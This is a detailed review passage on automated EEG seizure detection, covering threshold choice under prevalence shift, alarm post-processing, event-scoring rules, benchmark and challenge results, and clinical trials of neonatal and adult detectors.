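In the Stanford study, the prevalence was 0.6% according to the technicians' notes and 3.3% according to the specialists' labels. The two sets covered different patients, so the difference in labeling doesn't explain the whole gap, but a gap that large would greatly affect a matched threshold. Suppose detector A ran on recordings where the specialists' 3.3% was correct. With its threshold matched to 3.3%, it would flag 48 windows a day, catch 56% of seizure windows and produce 21 false positives. With its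 threshold matched to 0.6%, it would flag 9 windows a day and produce fewer than one false positive, but it would catch only 17% of seizure windows.

Specialists also disagree with one another. The three specialists in the implanted-device study gave the same label to 83% of the channels that all of them had annotated. The prevalence of seizures in those channels was 37% if a seizure label required all three votes, 42% if it required two and 52% if it required one.

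For newborns, Kljajic and colleagues report agreement among three readers using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. Kappa was 0.77 in a dataset from Helsinki and 0.80 in one from Cork. They also warn against keeping only the stretches on which all readers agree. Doing so discards ambiguous cases, and discards more of them as the number of readers rises. A threshold matched on the remaining data would reflect the prevalence among easy cases, but a bedside monitor also has to score difficult ones.

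How researchers segment a recording also changes the prevalence. Borovac and colleagues divided their recordings into 16-second segments and overlapped the seizure segments to get more examples. As a result, seizures make up 6.3% of the time in the adult test set but about 17% of the segments. A threshold matched to the prevalence among segments would flag far too much of a continuous recording.

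### Estimating prevalence without labels

A hospital could try to estimate the prevalence on a new ward from the detector's own output. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that this problem, known as quantification, is closely related to choosing a threshold by the share of cases flagged. The two common methods both assume that only the prevalence has changed, so seizure and non-seizure windows must each look the same as before.

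One method corrects the flagged share for the detector's known error rates. The hospital picks a threshold, measures the TPR and FPR there on labelled recordings, and then counts the share of windows, r, that the detector flags on the new ward. Solving the identity for r gives

π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At its old threshold, detector A has a TPR of 55.0% and an FPR of 1.39%, and it flags 1.66% of windows on the 0.5% ward. The formula estimates the prevalence as 0.27/53.6, or 0.5%, which is correct. The hospital can then raise the threshold until the detector flags 0.5% of windows.

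*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) requires that the TPR and FPR from the validation data also hold on the new data. It lists several ways to choose the threshold for estimating prevalence. One is to maximise TPR minus FPR (Youden's index), which is the denominator of the formula, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. Youden's index is therefore useful for estimating prevalence even if it is a poor way to set the alarm threshold.

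When seizures are rare, small changes in the FPR have a large effect on the estimated prevalence. If the FPR on the new ward were 1.6% instead of 1.39%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.9%, nearly double the true value. If it were 1.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. With one day of recording, the estimate would also have a typical random error of about 0.6 percentage points, more than the prevalence itself. About 100 patient-days would reduce this error to 0.06 points if all windows were independent, but neighbouring windows are not, so the hospital would need more.

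The other method, expectation-maximisation, uses the probabilities instead of the flagged share:

1. Start with the class balance used in training as the estimate of prevalence.
2. Rescale every window's odds from the training balance to the current estimate, using Elkan's correction.
3. Take the average of the rescaled probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

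A hypothetical detector trained on equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows gives only two scores, 90% and 10%. It gives the high score to 90% of seizure windows and 10% of the others. On a ward with 1% prevalence, 10.8% of windows get the high score. The prevalence estimate starts at 50%, falls to 18.6%, 9.5%, 6.3% and 4.7% in the first four rounds, and eventually settles at 1%. Stopping after one round would give the plain average of the scores, which is far too high.

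*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests expectation-maximisation on simulated shifts in prevalence. According to the paper, this method needs no labels from the new setting, whereas methods that correct for error rates need a labelled set to measure those rates. But expectation-maximisation needs the original probabilities to be calibrated, and seizure detectors' probabilities often are not.

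### How well calibrated seizure detectors are

Borovac and colleagues trained a small neural network on adult recordings and another on newborn ones. More than 83% of the predictions had a confidence above 0.9, whether they were right or wrong. The average gap between confidence and the share of correct predictions was 1.6 percentage points for adults and 8.8 for newborns. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks reduced the gap to 0.6 and 4.7 points. The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to make them less extreme, but it helped little.

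These averages can make calibration look better than it was, because non-seizure segments made up most of the adult test set and calibration was worse on seizure segments. The networks had trained on batches that were half seizure, so expectation-maximisation would have to start from a seizure prevalence of 50%, even though seizures made up 4.4% of the training recordings.

The scores from the network for the implanted device closely followed the specialists' votes. The average score was between 0.92 and 0.95 when all three specialists saw a seizure, between 0.32 and 0.42 when one did, and between 0.12 and 0.19 when none did. Averaging the scores would therefore give an estimated seizure prevalence of at least 12% in channels where no specialist had marked a seizure.

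A hospital that labels some of its own recordings can correct this more directly. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) takes a small labelled sample from the new setting and shifts the log-odds of every score by the same amount, chosen so that the average score equals the prevalence in the sample. The correction can change which scores pass a fixed probability cut-off, but not their order. It is too slow for bedside use because someone has to label the sample first.

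### When more than the prevalence changes

In their review of work on prevalence shift, Jaspers and colleagues list three things to revisit when a medical model moves to a new setting: the calibration of its scores, its threshold and how its performance is measured. Prevalence can change with the season or with how a hospital selects patients, and a change in patient selection often affects more than prevalence.

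Vangala and colleagues found that the training pool and official test set of chest X-rays differed in more than the share of pneumonia. They trained a classifier to tell which of the two sets an image came from. If only the share of pneumonia had differed, the classifier should have done no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5, among images with the same diagnosis. It reached 0.66 for pneumonia images and 0.90 for normal images. Neither method of estimating prevalence would be reliable here, because the healthy children's images differed between the two sets.

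The same thing could easily happen with EEG. Intensive care patients without seizures often have abnormal recordings, which the Stanford detectors flagged more often than ordinary recordings. A threshold from an epilepsy unit could therefore have a higher FPR in intensive care, and the formula would count the extra false positives as seizures. The hospital would then lower the threshold to match the inflated prevalence estimate, which would produce still more false positives.

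*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that nobody can determine a model's performance from unlabelled data without assuming something about how the new data relate to the old. It recommends a manual review when the estimated prevalence differs substantially from the prevalence in the validation data. For a seizure detector, that would mean asking a specialist to read some of the new recordings before changing the threshold.

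### Thresholds for individual patients

A single threshold can suit some patients much better than others, even when it is right for the group. With the implanted device, the FPR was 11% for electrodes in the inner part of the temporal lobe and 23% for electrodes in the outer layer of the brain, at a cut-off of 0.5 and with the first specialist's labels as the truth. Patient-specific thresholds address this problem and don't require an estimate of prevalence. Kartali and colleagues chose theirs from recordings that experts had already annotated, but Chua and colleagues' method needs at most four labels from each new patient.

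Their detector first analyses the patient's whole recording with a standard threshold. An EEG technologist then looks at two possible seizures, one with a score just above the threshold and one just below. If neither is a seizure, the program raises the threshold. If both are, it lowers the threshold, and if only one is, it makes no change. After raising the threshold, it shows the technologist up to two more events to decide how far to go. The possible new thresholds come from the range that worked best for other patients.

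The researchers tested this on 529 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 15 patients, who had 63 seizures in total. Average sensitivity rose from 62% to 78%, while false detections rose from 0.11 to 0.18 an hour, or from 2.6 to 4.3 a day. That is very roughly four more false detections for each extra seizure caught. On the researchers' combined measure, the distance from perfect performance was 0.37, close to the 0.34 for thresholds chosen with full knowledge of each patient's seizures. However, with only 15 patients, the study could not have reliably detected a modest difference.

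For a patient without seizures, this procedure has an advantage over flagging a fixed share of the recording. Every event the technologist saw would be a false detection, so the threshold would go up. The study couldn't test this, because all 15 patients had seizures.

The method also needs the events to have happened already, and Chua and colleagues designed it for reviewing recordings afterwards. They note that epilepsy units often aim to capture about three typical seizures, so a unit reading the EEG live might be about to discharge the patient by the time it had recorded four suspicious events.

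## Retrospective benchmarks: from scored windows to false alarms per day

In *A High Accuracy Electrographic Seizure Classifier Trained Using Semi-Supervised Labeling*, Barry, Desai and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 90-second recordings from NeuroPace's implanted brain stimulator. It correctly classified 94.26% of the channels with a seizure and 97.17% of those without, in patients who were not in the training data. An hour contains 40 segments of 90 seconds, so an error rate of 2.83% means about 1.1 false positives an hour on each channel, or 27 a day. A patient with three seizures a month would get nearly 300 false positives for each seizure detected.

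In a second group of 80 patients, Barry and colleagues counted a recording as a seizure if the network flagged any of its channels, which lowered the accuracy on non-seizure recordings to 91.89%. At that rate, continuous monitoring would produce 3.2 false positives an hour, or 78 a day.

These extrapolations may be too pessimistic. The device had stored the recordings because it detected long abnormal patterns, and ordinary brain activity would probably cause fewer errors. Several wrong segments in a row might also count as a single alarm. Barry and colleagues suggest that the network could still help with reviewing recordings afterwards, since a person would need to check only about 3% of the data.

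At the same specificity, shorter windows produce more wrongly flagged windows per hour. *A Multimodal Pre-trained Network for Integrated EEG-Video Seizure Detection* (2026) reports a specificity of 97.19% for one-second windows, which is about 101 wrongly flagged seconds an hour. Yet the reported rate is only 2.5 false alarms an hour, because wrongly flagged seconds tend to come in runs.

*Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices* compares several detectors that use few electrodes. One has a specificity of 95.7% on three-second windows and 52 false positives an hour. That is 4.3% of the 1,200 windows in an hour, so every wrong window seems to be counted as a separate alarm. The paper's own detector has a specificity of 99.9% and 0.65 false positives an hour on a different dataset. The false-positive rates differ by a factor of 80, although the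 specificities differ by only 4.2 percentage points. Even the lower rate is about 16 false positives a day, and the paper considers one a day the most that all patients would accept.

### Turning flagged windows into alarms

Most detectors process their flagged windows before raising an alarm. The hypothetical hour below shows the effect of this processing for a detector that scores ten-second windows and uses a fixed threshold.

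| Time (minutes:seconds) | What the recording contains | What the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Ordinary activity | One window |
| 10:00–12:20 | First seizure | 10:20–10:40 and 10:50–11:00 |
| 20:00–23:10 | Chewing | 20:00–20:30, 21:10–21:40 and 22:40–23:10 |
| 26:00–27:00 | Second seizure | 26:10–26:50 |
| 45:00, 51:00 and 57:00 | Ordinary activity | One window each time |

The seizures occupy 20 of the 360 windows, and the detector flags 20, so the threshold matches the prevalence. But if each unbroken run of flagged windows raises an alarm, the detector raises ten alarms for two seizures. Matching determines how many windows the detector flags, but not how they are grouped. A detector could also match the total by flagging one long artefact and missing both seizures.

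The next table applies the common processing rules to these flags, one at a time except in the last row.

| Rule | Alarms | False alarms | Seizures with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join adjacent windows only | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Smoothing: at least two of three neighbouring windows flagged | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum duration of 30 seconds | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Merging of flags less than 90 seconds apart | 7 | 5 | 2 |
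| Refractory period: no new alarm for ten minutes after an alarm | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Smoothing, then merging | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Smoothing removes the isolated windows and fills the short gap in the first seizure. Many detectors smooth the scores instead of the flags. *LookAroundNet* (2026), for example, moves its window forward two seconds at a time and averages the overlapping predictions. Either way, a live detector has to wait for enough windows before it responds, so smoothing tends to delay true alarms.

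A minimum duration also removes stray flags, but here it misses the first seizure because the detector never flagged 30 consecutive seconds of it. Merging combines the flags from the three bursts of chewing into one alarm but does not remove the isolated errors.

A refractory period limits how often an alarm can sound, whatever caused it. In this hour, the false alarm at 02:00 suppresses the alarm for the first seizure, and the one at 20:00 suppresses the alarm for the second. With a shorter period of five minutes, the detector would have sounded an alarm for both seizures and given five false alarms.

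Smoothing and merging also undo the match between flagged time and seizure time. The detector now marks 26 windows as seizure, because the merged chewing alarm includes the gaps between the bursts. A developer who wants the final output to match the prevalence would have to choose these rules before setting the threshold.

### One output, several scores

Researchers then compare the alarms with an expert's annotations. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way to do this. The framework scores the output both second by second and event by event, because a doctor needs event-by-event scores to know how many seizures the detector missed or how many false alarms it raised.

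In event scoring, any overlap with a seizure counts as a detection. The SzCORE framework also accepts detections up to 30 seconds before a seizure or 60 seconds after it. EPFL's web page for the project, *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, explains that neurologists often disagree slightly about when a seizure starts and ends. The framework merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits those longer than five minutes.

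The framework leaves out specificity and accuracy because both look too good when seizures are rare and because there is no clear way to count non-seizure events.

*Multi-center Assessment of CNN-Transformer with Belief Matching Loss* (Peh, Thangavel and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter rule, under which a detection must overlap a seizure by at least ten seconds and 30%. The smoothed output from the invented hour would get the following scores.

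| Scoring rule | Sensitivity | Precision | False positives in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window by window | 35% | 44% | 9 windows |
| Any overlap | 100% | 40% | 3 events |
| At least ten seconds and 30% overlap | 50% | 20% | 4 events |
| SzCORE events | 100% | 67% | 1 event |

The stricter rule rejects the detection of the first seizure because it covers only 21% of the seizure, and also counts that detection as a false positive. SzCORE gives the best score because it merges the chewing detections into one event. Its tolerance doesn't affect the score here, but it would have if the detector had not flagged the second seizure until 40 seconds after it ended. SzCORE would count that as a detection, while plain overlap would count a miss and a false positive.

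Peh and colleagues found similar differences with real output. On Swiss recordings from electrodes inside the skull, their detector made 0.9 false positives an hour under three event-scoring rules. Under a fourth rule, which gives full credit only when a detection lines up exactly with the seizure, the same output had 6.4 false positives an hour, and its precision fell from 88% to 52%.

Generous scoring rules also let more chance alarms count as correct. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* counts a warning as correct if a seizure follows within a set period, and compares its results with random alarms. The system correctly warned of 97 of 141 seizures (69%), with 1.25 false alarms an hour. By the paper's formula, random alarms at that rate would catch about 46% of seizures with a half-hour prediction period. Seizure detection uses much shorter periods, so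 chance matters less, but a detector that raises hundreds of alarms a day will still catch some seizures by accident.

### Nine settings of a newborn detector

The best way to present a detector's performance is to give its sensitivity and false-alarm rate at several thresholds. Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates*, did this for a later version of the Cork algorithm than the one Temko and colleagues had tested on 17 babies. They ran it on 4,060 hours of unedited EEG from 70 newborns in Cork and London. An expert had marked 2,061 seizures in 35 of the babies. The table gives medians across babies for seven of the paper's nine thresholds, counting any overlap between an alarm and a marked seizure as a detection.

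| Threshold | Seizures found | False detections an hour | False detections a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.1% | 4.35 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 85.7% | 1.20 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 75.0% | 0.36 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 0.12 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 23.7% | 0 | 0 |

Mathieson and colleagues consider thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5 acceptable for clinical use. They base this on a "perceived expectation" that a detector should find at least half of the seizures and make no more than one false detection every two hours.

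False detection rates varied widely between babies, which the medians don't show. At a threshold of 0.5, a quarter of the babies had at least 0.18 false detections an hour, more than four a day. Two babies had especially high rates because the EEG had picked up their breathing or pulse.

An algorithm can match an expert's seizure time and still miss many seizures. At a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm marked a median of 81 minutes of seizure per baby with seizures, close to the expert's 80, but it found only about half of the seizures. At 0.4, where its second-by-second agreement with the expert was highest, it marked a median of 35 seizures per baby, while the expert marked 22.

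The best threshold depended on the purpose. A threshold of 0.8 was best for identifying which babies had any seizures. At that setting, the algorithm made at least one detection in 30 of the 35 babies with seizures and raised no false alarms in 31 of the 35 without. It could identify most of the babies with seizures while finding fewer than a quarter of individual seizures, because one detection per baby is enough.

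### One detector on five other datasets

Peh and colleagues trained their detector on adult scalp recordings from Temple University Hospital and ran it on five other datasets without retraining it. The next table gives results under their minimum-overlap rule for two window lengths.

| Dataset | Sensitivity, 3 s windows | False positives an hour, 3 s | Sensitivity, 20 s windows | False positives an hour, 20 s |
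|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, children (CHB-MIT) | 70% | 1.1 | 77% | 0.4 |
| Switzerland, adults, inside the skull | 94% | 0.9 | 85% | 3.0 |
| Helsinki, newborns | 52% | 2.9 | 25% | 0.4 |
| IEEGP, inside the skull, people and dogs | 67% | 2.2 | 45% | 0.5 |
| EIM, adults, inside the skull | 100% | 1.5 | 95% | 0.5 |

The detector did worst on newborns, whose seizures look very different from those of the adults it was trained on. Longer windows reduced false positives in four of the five datasets but more than tripled them in the Swiss one, so the best setting may differ between hospitals.

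Peh and colleagues report a precision of 100% and 1.5 false positives an hour for the EIM dataset, which is impossible unless the two averages cover different recordings. For the Temple data, they report 4.425 false positives an hour in the abstract but 0.425 in the results table. At the public Temple collection's rate of about 2.7 seizures an hour, their sensitivity of 77% and precision of 43% would imply about 2.8 false positives an hour, so 0.425 looks too low.

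The median false-positive rate on the Temple data was zero, so a minority of recordings produced all the false positives. *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* found the same pattern with a small sensor system. Its algorithm detected 21 of 24 seizures and averaged 0.087 false positives an hour. One patient had 99 false positives in 93 hours, while no other patient had more than 0.17 an hour.

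### The SzCORE challenge

*SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest independent comparison so far, a 2025 competition. Teams submitted finished programs, and the organisers ran them on private recordings from an epilepsy monitoring unit in Denmark. Three specialists had annotated the recordings, which covered 4,360 hours from 65 patients and contained 398 seizures, or about 2.2 per day of recording. The organisers evaluated 28 programs from 19 teams, some of which submitted several versions.

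They scored events by the SzCORE rules and ranked the programs by F1. The table shows a selection, with results averaged over patients.

| Program | Sensitivity | Precision | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 37% | 29% | 1 |
| S4Seizure v2 | 30% | 25% | 2 |
| S4Seizure v1 | 49% | 19% | 7 |
| S4Seizure v3 | 56% | 14% | 13 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v2 | 72% | 8% | 29 |
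| SD2025 v2 | 70% | 3% | 86 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 290 |

The winner missed nearly two-thirds of the seizures. No program found more than 60% with fewer than 29 false positives a day.

STORM's result, with a sensitivity of 99%, is almost the same as that of a program that flags the entire recording. Such a program would have a sensitivity of 100% and about 288 events a day, because SzCORE splits long events every five minutes.

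The three versions of S4Seizure differ only in their thresholds. Going from v2 to v1 detects about 0.4 more seizures a day and adds about five false positives a day, or roughly 12 for each extra seizure. Going from v1 to v3 adds about 40 false positives for each extra seizure. v2 and v1 have the same F1, 27%, but a hospital might strongly prefer one of them.

The winner also depends on the averaging method. When Dan and colleagues ranked the programs within each patient and then averaged the ranks, HySEIZa v1 came first, with a sensitivity of 60% and 13 false positives a day, and Sz Transformer came ninth. The difference between those two was not statistically significant. Programs that flag few seizures do badly in this ranking because their F1 drops to zero in any patient for whom they detect none.

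Even the winner's precision is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reported a precision of 45% and an F1 of 43%, while a later version reports 29% precision and an F1 of 32%. Both versions report the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, which would give about 147 true and 243 false positives over the whole dataset, a precision of 38%. Averages over patients can differ from this because a patient with one alarm counts as much as a patient with fifty, and because precision is undefined for a patient with no alarms.

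The programs did much worse in the challenge than their developers had reported. S4Seizure had an F1 of 22% to 27%, compared with a reported 62% to 70%, and ConvNet had 3%, compared with a reported figure between 80% and 90%. Other published results also look better than those in the challenge. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* cites a review of detectors for multichannel EEG that found a median sensitivity of 81% and a median of 0.3 false detections an hour, about seven a day.

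Dan and colleagues found that the seizures few programs detected were shorter, with a median of 48 seconds compared with 118 for the easily detected ones. In 15 of the 65 patients, all of the top five programs had an F1 of zero. For 91% of false positives, fewer than a quarter of the programs made the same mistake. This suggests that requiring two different programs to agree could remove many false alarms, although it would also miss seizures that only one of them detects.

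The organisers have kept the test open to new submissions, so the 2025 results are a starting point rather than a limit on what detectors can do. They note that commercial products usually run at a more sensitive setting. One product had an F1 of 44% in a separate study that used different recordings and slightly more lenient scoring.

### Foundation models and newer benchmarks

Developers train EEG foundation models on large amounts of unlabelled recordings, then adapt them to a task such as seizure detection. One of the best known, LaBraM, was trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG from around 20 datasets. The challenge included two SD2025 entries based on LaBraM. One found 74% of seizures with 188 false positives a day, and the other found 70% with 86. These results are poor, but they reflect one team's adaptation and a particular choice of threshold, so they do not rule out better detectors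 based on the same model.

Recent benchmarks use event scoring more often, though not always in the same way. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), which compares foundation models, joins adjacent ten-second windows into events and measures sensitivity at many false-alarm rates. It puts those rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 false alarm an hour counts as much as the range from 1 to 10. The resulting score gives low rates much more weight than AUROC does, but it is still an average over thresholds.

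*EEGAgentBench* (2026) applies SzCORE-style scoring to agents built on language models and averages F1 over 24 subjects. *RobustSeiz* (2026), which tests how well detectors handle noise and changes of recording environment, adds up all the detections in a dataset before calculating F1, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the challenge. The benchmark also reports the delay of each detection, because an alarm near the end of a long seizure can get full credit in event scoring but come too late for prompt treatment.

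### Selected recordings and balanced test sets

In many public datasets, a day of recording contains far more seizures than a day of monitoring would. Files were kept for the Temple collection if they were likely to contain seizures, judged partly by what existing detection algorithms had found. The next table shows the precision of a hypothetical detector that finds half of all seizures and raises five false alarms a day in every dataset.

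| Dataset | Seizures a day of recording | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 66 | 87% |
| Siena | 8.8 | 47% |
| CHB-MIT | 4.8 | 33% |
| Danish challenge data | 2.2 | 18% |
| SeizeIT1 | 1.0 | 9% |

Real programs show the same tendency. One challenge entry, eventNet, had an F1 of 53% on the Siena recordings, 22% on SeizeIT1 and 14% on the Danish data. Even the Danish recordings include only patients who had at least one seizure during their stay, so they cannot show how many false alarms the programs would raise in patients who have no seizures.

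Researchers sometimes leave out difficult stretches of recording as well. *CG-MambaNet* (2026), a study of seizure prediction, calculates false alarms only from recordings at least four hours away from any seizure. A device in use would also run during the excluded hours, and the paper says its rates should not be read as clinical alarm rates.

Balanced test sets make precision look even better. Barry and colleagues tested their network on 2,915 seizure segments from the Temple data and an equal number of non-seizure segments. It correctly classified 68.2% of the seizure segments and 72% of the others, for a precision of about 71%. If 1% of segments contained seizures, the same error rates would give a precision of 2.4% and about 11 false positives an hour.

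Mathieson and colleagues balanced the number of babies with and without seizures, rather than the number of segments. They included every baby with seizures and randomly chose an equal number from the 72 without. This balancing affects precision more than the number of false alarms, because the two groups had similar false-alarm rates.

### Shared patients and tuned thresholds

A detector trained on a patient's EEG may recognise that patient's patterns in the test data. In the SzCORE framework, Dan and colleagues therefore recommend that no patient appear in both the training and the test data, unless the detector is meant to be personalised. They recommend training a personalised detector only on recordings made before the test recordings. The 2.5 false alarms an hour reported at the start of this section came from a random split of recording sessions, which can put one subject's sessions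 in both the training and the test data.

Foundation models make it harder to check that training and test patients are separate. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) kept the two groups apart when adapting a model to recognise types of seizure. But the model had already been trained on unlabelled Temple recordings, including some from 30 of the study's 206 subjects. That earlier training used no seizure labels, so the effect may be small, but not all the test patients were new to the model.

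Developers can also choose settings after seeing the test results. Peh and colleagues highlight results from three-second windows for the Temple data and ten-second windows for the Boston children. A hospital would have to choose one window length and a threshold before knowing which worked best on its patients. The forecasting system missed its false-alarm target, which shows that a threshold may not carry over to new patients.

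Finally, analysis of a finished recording can use information that a live alarm would not have. With three-second windows, the detector built by Peh and colleagues marked seizures in the Temple data as starting a median of two seconds before the experts' start times. Peh and colleagues explain that the program uses later parts of the recording to decide whether an earlier part belongs to a seizure. A bedside detector would have to wait for that later EEG before sounding an alarm.

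## Trials and devices in use: alarms in hospital and at home

A retrospective benchmark counts the alarms a detector would have raised, but it can't show whether they would have helped anyone. Researchers can learn that only by running the detector beside patients while staff decide what to do. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a 2024 review, lists only one multicentre randomised trial that did this with newborns.

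### A randomised trial in eight newborn units

Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, tested ANSeR, the Cork detector that Mathieson and colleagues had earlier run on stored recordings. Eight intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK enrolled 264 babies who had suspected seizures or a high risk of them. Half were randomly assigned to the algorithm group and half to a control group. All the babies had continuous EEG. In the algorithm group, a laptop by the cot also showed the probability of seizure as a running graph. When the probability passed 0.5, an alarm sounded and a red marker appeared on the EEG display.

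Every hour, staff recorded on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. They knew which babies had the algorithm, but the experts who later read the recordings did not. A seizure counted only if two experts' markings overlapped for at least 30 seconds. An antiseizure drug counted as inappropriate if no confirmed seizure occurred in the hour staff gave it or in the hour before.

| | With the algorithm | Without it |
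|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff thought had them | 15 of 96 (16%) | 10 of 92 (11%) |
| Hours with seizures that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66%) | 177 of 391 (45%) |
| Hours marked as seizure that contained none | 97 of 247 (39%) | 80 of 214 (37%) |
| Babies with seizures given an inappropriate drug | 12 of 32 (38%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |
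| Babies without seizures given an inappropriate drug | 10 of 96 (10%) | 4 of 92 (4%) |

The only clear difference is in the third row. Staff with the algorithm recognised 21 percentage points more of the seizure hours (95% confidence interval 4 to 37 points). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 25 points. The gain was larger at weekends (73% against 37%) than on weekdays (64% against 47%), perhaps because fewer EEG experts work at weekends. But the researchers chose that comparison after the trial, and the weekend figures come from only 23 babies.

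The algorithm did not help staff identify which babies had seizures. This is compatible with the gain in seizure hours identified, because babies with many seizure hours contribute most to that measure and are also the easiest to identify without help. All six babies whom staff missed in the algorithm group had 40 minutes of seizure or less. The algorithm raised no alarm for two of them, and staff apparently missed the other four despite an alarm.

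Among babies without seizures, the share given an inappropriate drug was 6 percentage points higher with the algorithm, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 13.5 points (last row of the table). This is less reassuring than Pavel and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm is safe and did not lead to unnecessary drugs, though the trial was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. It was also too small to show whether better recognition reduced the time babies spent in seizure. The median was 32 minutes with the algorithm and 47 without, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and the protocol left treatment to each hospital.

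The false detections in the table are hours that staff marked wrongly, not alarms. There was about one for every three days of monitoring in the algorithm group, and slightly fewer in the other group. On the stored recordings, a threshold of 0.5 had given about one false alarm a day. The researchers chose this threshold, the strictest in the range they considered acceptable, because they expected frequent false alarms to make staff lose confidence in the device and silence it.

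The Wellcome Trust and Science Foundation Ireland funded the trial, and according to Pavel and colleagues the manufacturer Nihon Kohden supplied EEG monitors.

Pavel and colleagues review two smaller studies with similar findings. In a pilot study of 40 newborns, staff could see the EEG trend and the output of Recognize, a commercial detector, for half of the babies. The detector found 615 of 1,116 seizures (55%), with about two false alarms a day. Staff recognised seizures in only 12 of the 25 babies who had them, seven in the group with the visible display and five in the other group. In a 2019 study of Persyst software in newborns, staff found the detector useful but reported many false detections.

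The consortium behind the ANSeR trial has since tried to predict which babies with a brain injury from lack of oxygen will go on to have seizures (Pavel, O'Toole and colleagues, *Machine learning for the early prediction of infants with electrographic seizures*). A unit could use such a prediction to decide which babies to monitor. This would raise the prevalence of seizures among monitored babies and therefore the precision of any alarm.

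### Rapid EEG for adults

In emergency departments and intensive care units for adults, staff can put on a reduced set of electrodes in minutes and use software to monitor for status epilepticus. The best-studied program is Clarity, from the American company Ceribell. According to *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, Clarity classifies each ten-second stretch of EEG as seizure or not. It alerts staff when the seizure burden, the share of stretches in the last five minutes classified as seizure, passes 90%.

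An alert requires at least 27 of the 30 stretches in five minutes to look like seizure. Scattered errors almost never add up to that many, and an ordinary two-minute seizure fills only 12. The threshold is this high because the alert is for an emergency in which seizure activity doesn't stop.

*Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a test on 665 recordings from 11 hospitals, each read by at least two epilepsy specialists. Version 6.0 of the algorithm had a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 97% and a precision of 53%. It missed one case of status epilepticus and raised 17 false alerts. These figures imply that 20 of the 665 patients had status epilepticus and that the algorithm detected 19.

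An earlier version had the same sensitivity, a specificity of 94% and a precision of 32%, which implies about 40 false alerts. So a gain of only three percentage points in specificity removed more than half of the false alerts. The review also gives a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of the patients without an alert did not have status epilepticus. This is only slightly better than the 97% that a device that never alerted would have scored.

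There were 17 false alerts among 645 patients without status epilepticus, or about one for every 38 patients. According to the review, only one of the 17 was on an EEG without epileptiform activity, so a specialist would probably want to see most of these recordings anyway.

A lower burden threshold makes the program a screening tool, more useful for ruling out status epilepticus than for raising an alarm. *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* tested thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% on recordings from 353 adults. A burden of 10% means 30 seconds of seizure in five minutes. At that threshold, according to *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, sensitivity was 88% and specificity 60%, so the program flagged about four in ten of the patients it should not have flagged. In 235 recordings from the Yale New Haven hospitals, the 10% threshold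 caught 88% of definite or possible status epilepticus, and a patient below it had a 98% chance of not having the condition.

All three studies were retrospective. They compared the software's output with specialists' readings and did not measure whether an alert changed what doctors did or how soon they did it. Ceribell staff also took part in this research. Baharan Kamousi, who led the study of 353 adults, is one of the developers who signed the letter *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm* (Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023). They agree with an outside evaluation that AI is not ready to replace neurologists, and write that they never designed the program to replace trained readers.

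Hospitals are also trying to automate the reading of full EEGs as they are recorded. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Piramidal that aims to replace specialists' intermittent review of intensive care recordings. Such a system would face much lower prevalence than Clarity's alert does, because it would have to find brief seizures in days of recording instead of one prolonged emergency.

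### Wearables for convulsive seizures

Alarms at home are usually meant to wake or call somebody when a person has a tonic-clonic seizure. *Seizure Detection Devices* summarises a joint guideline on wearable detectors from the International League Against Epilepsy and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology. The guideline recommends clinically validated devices for tonic-clonic seizures when there are serious safety concerns, particularly for people who are unsupervised and don't share a bedroom. Somebody must also be able to respond to the alarm within five minutes. The recommendation is weak, although the working group rated the evidence on accuracy as high.

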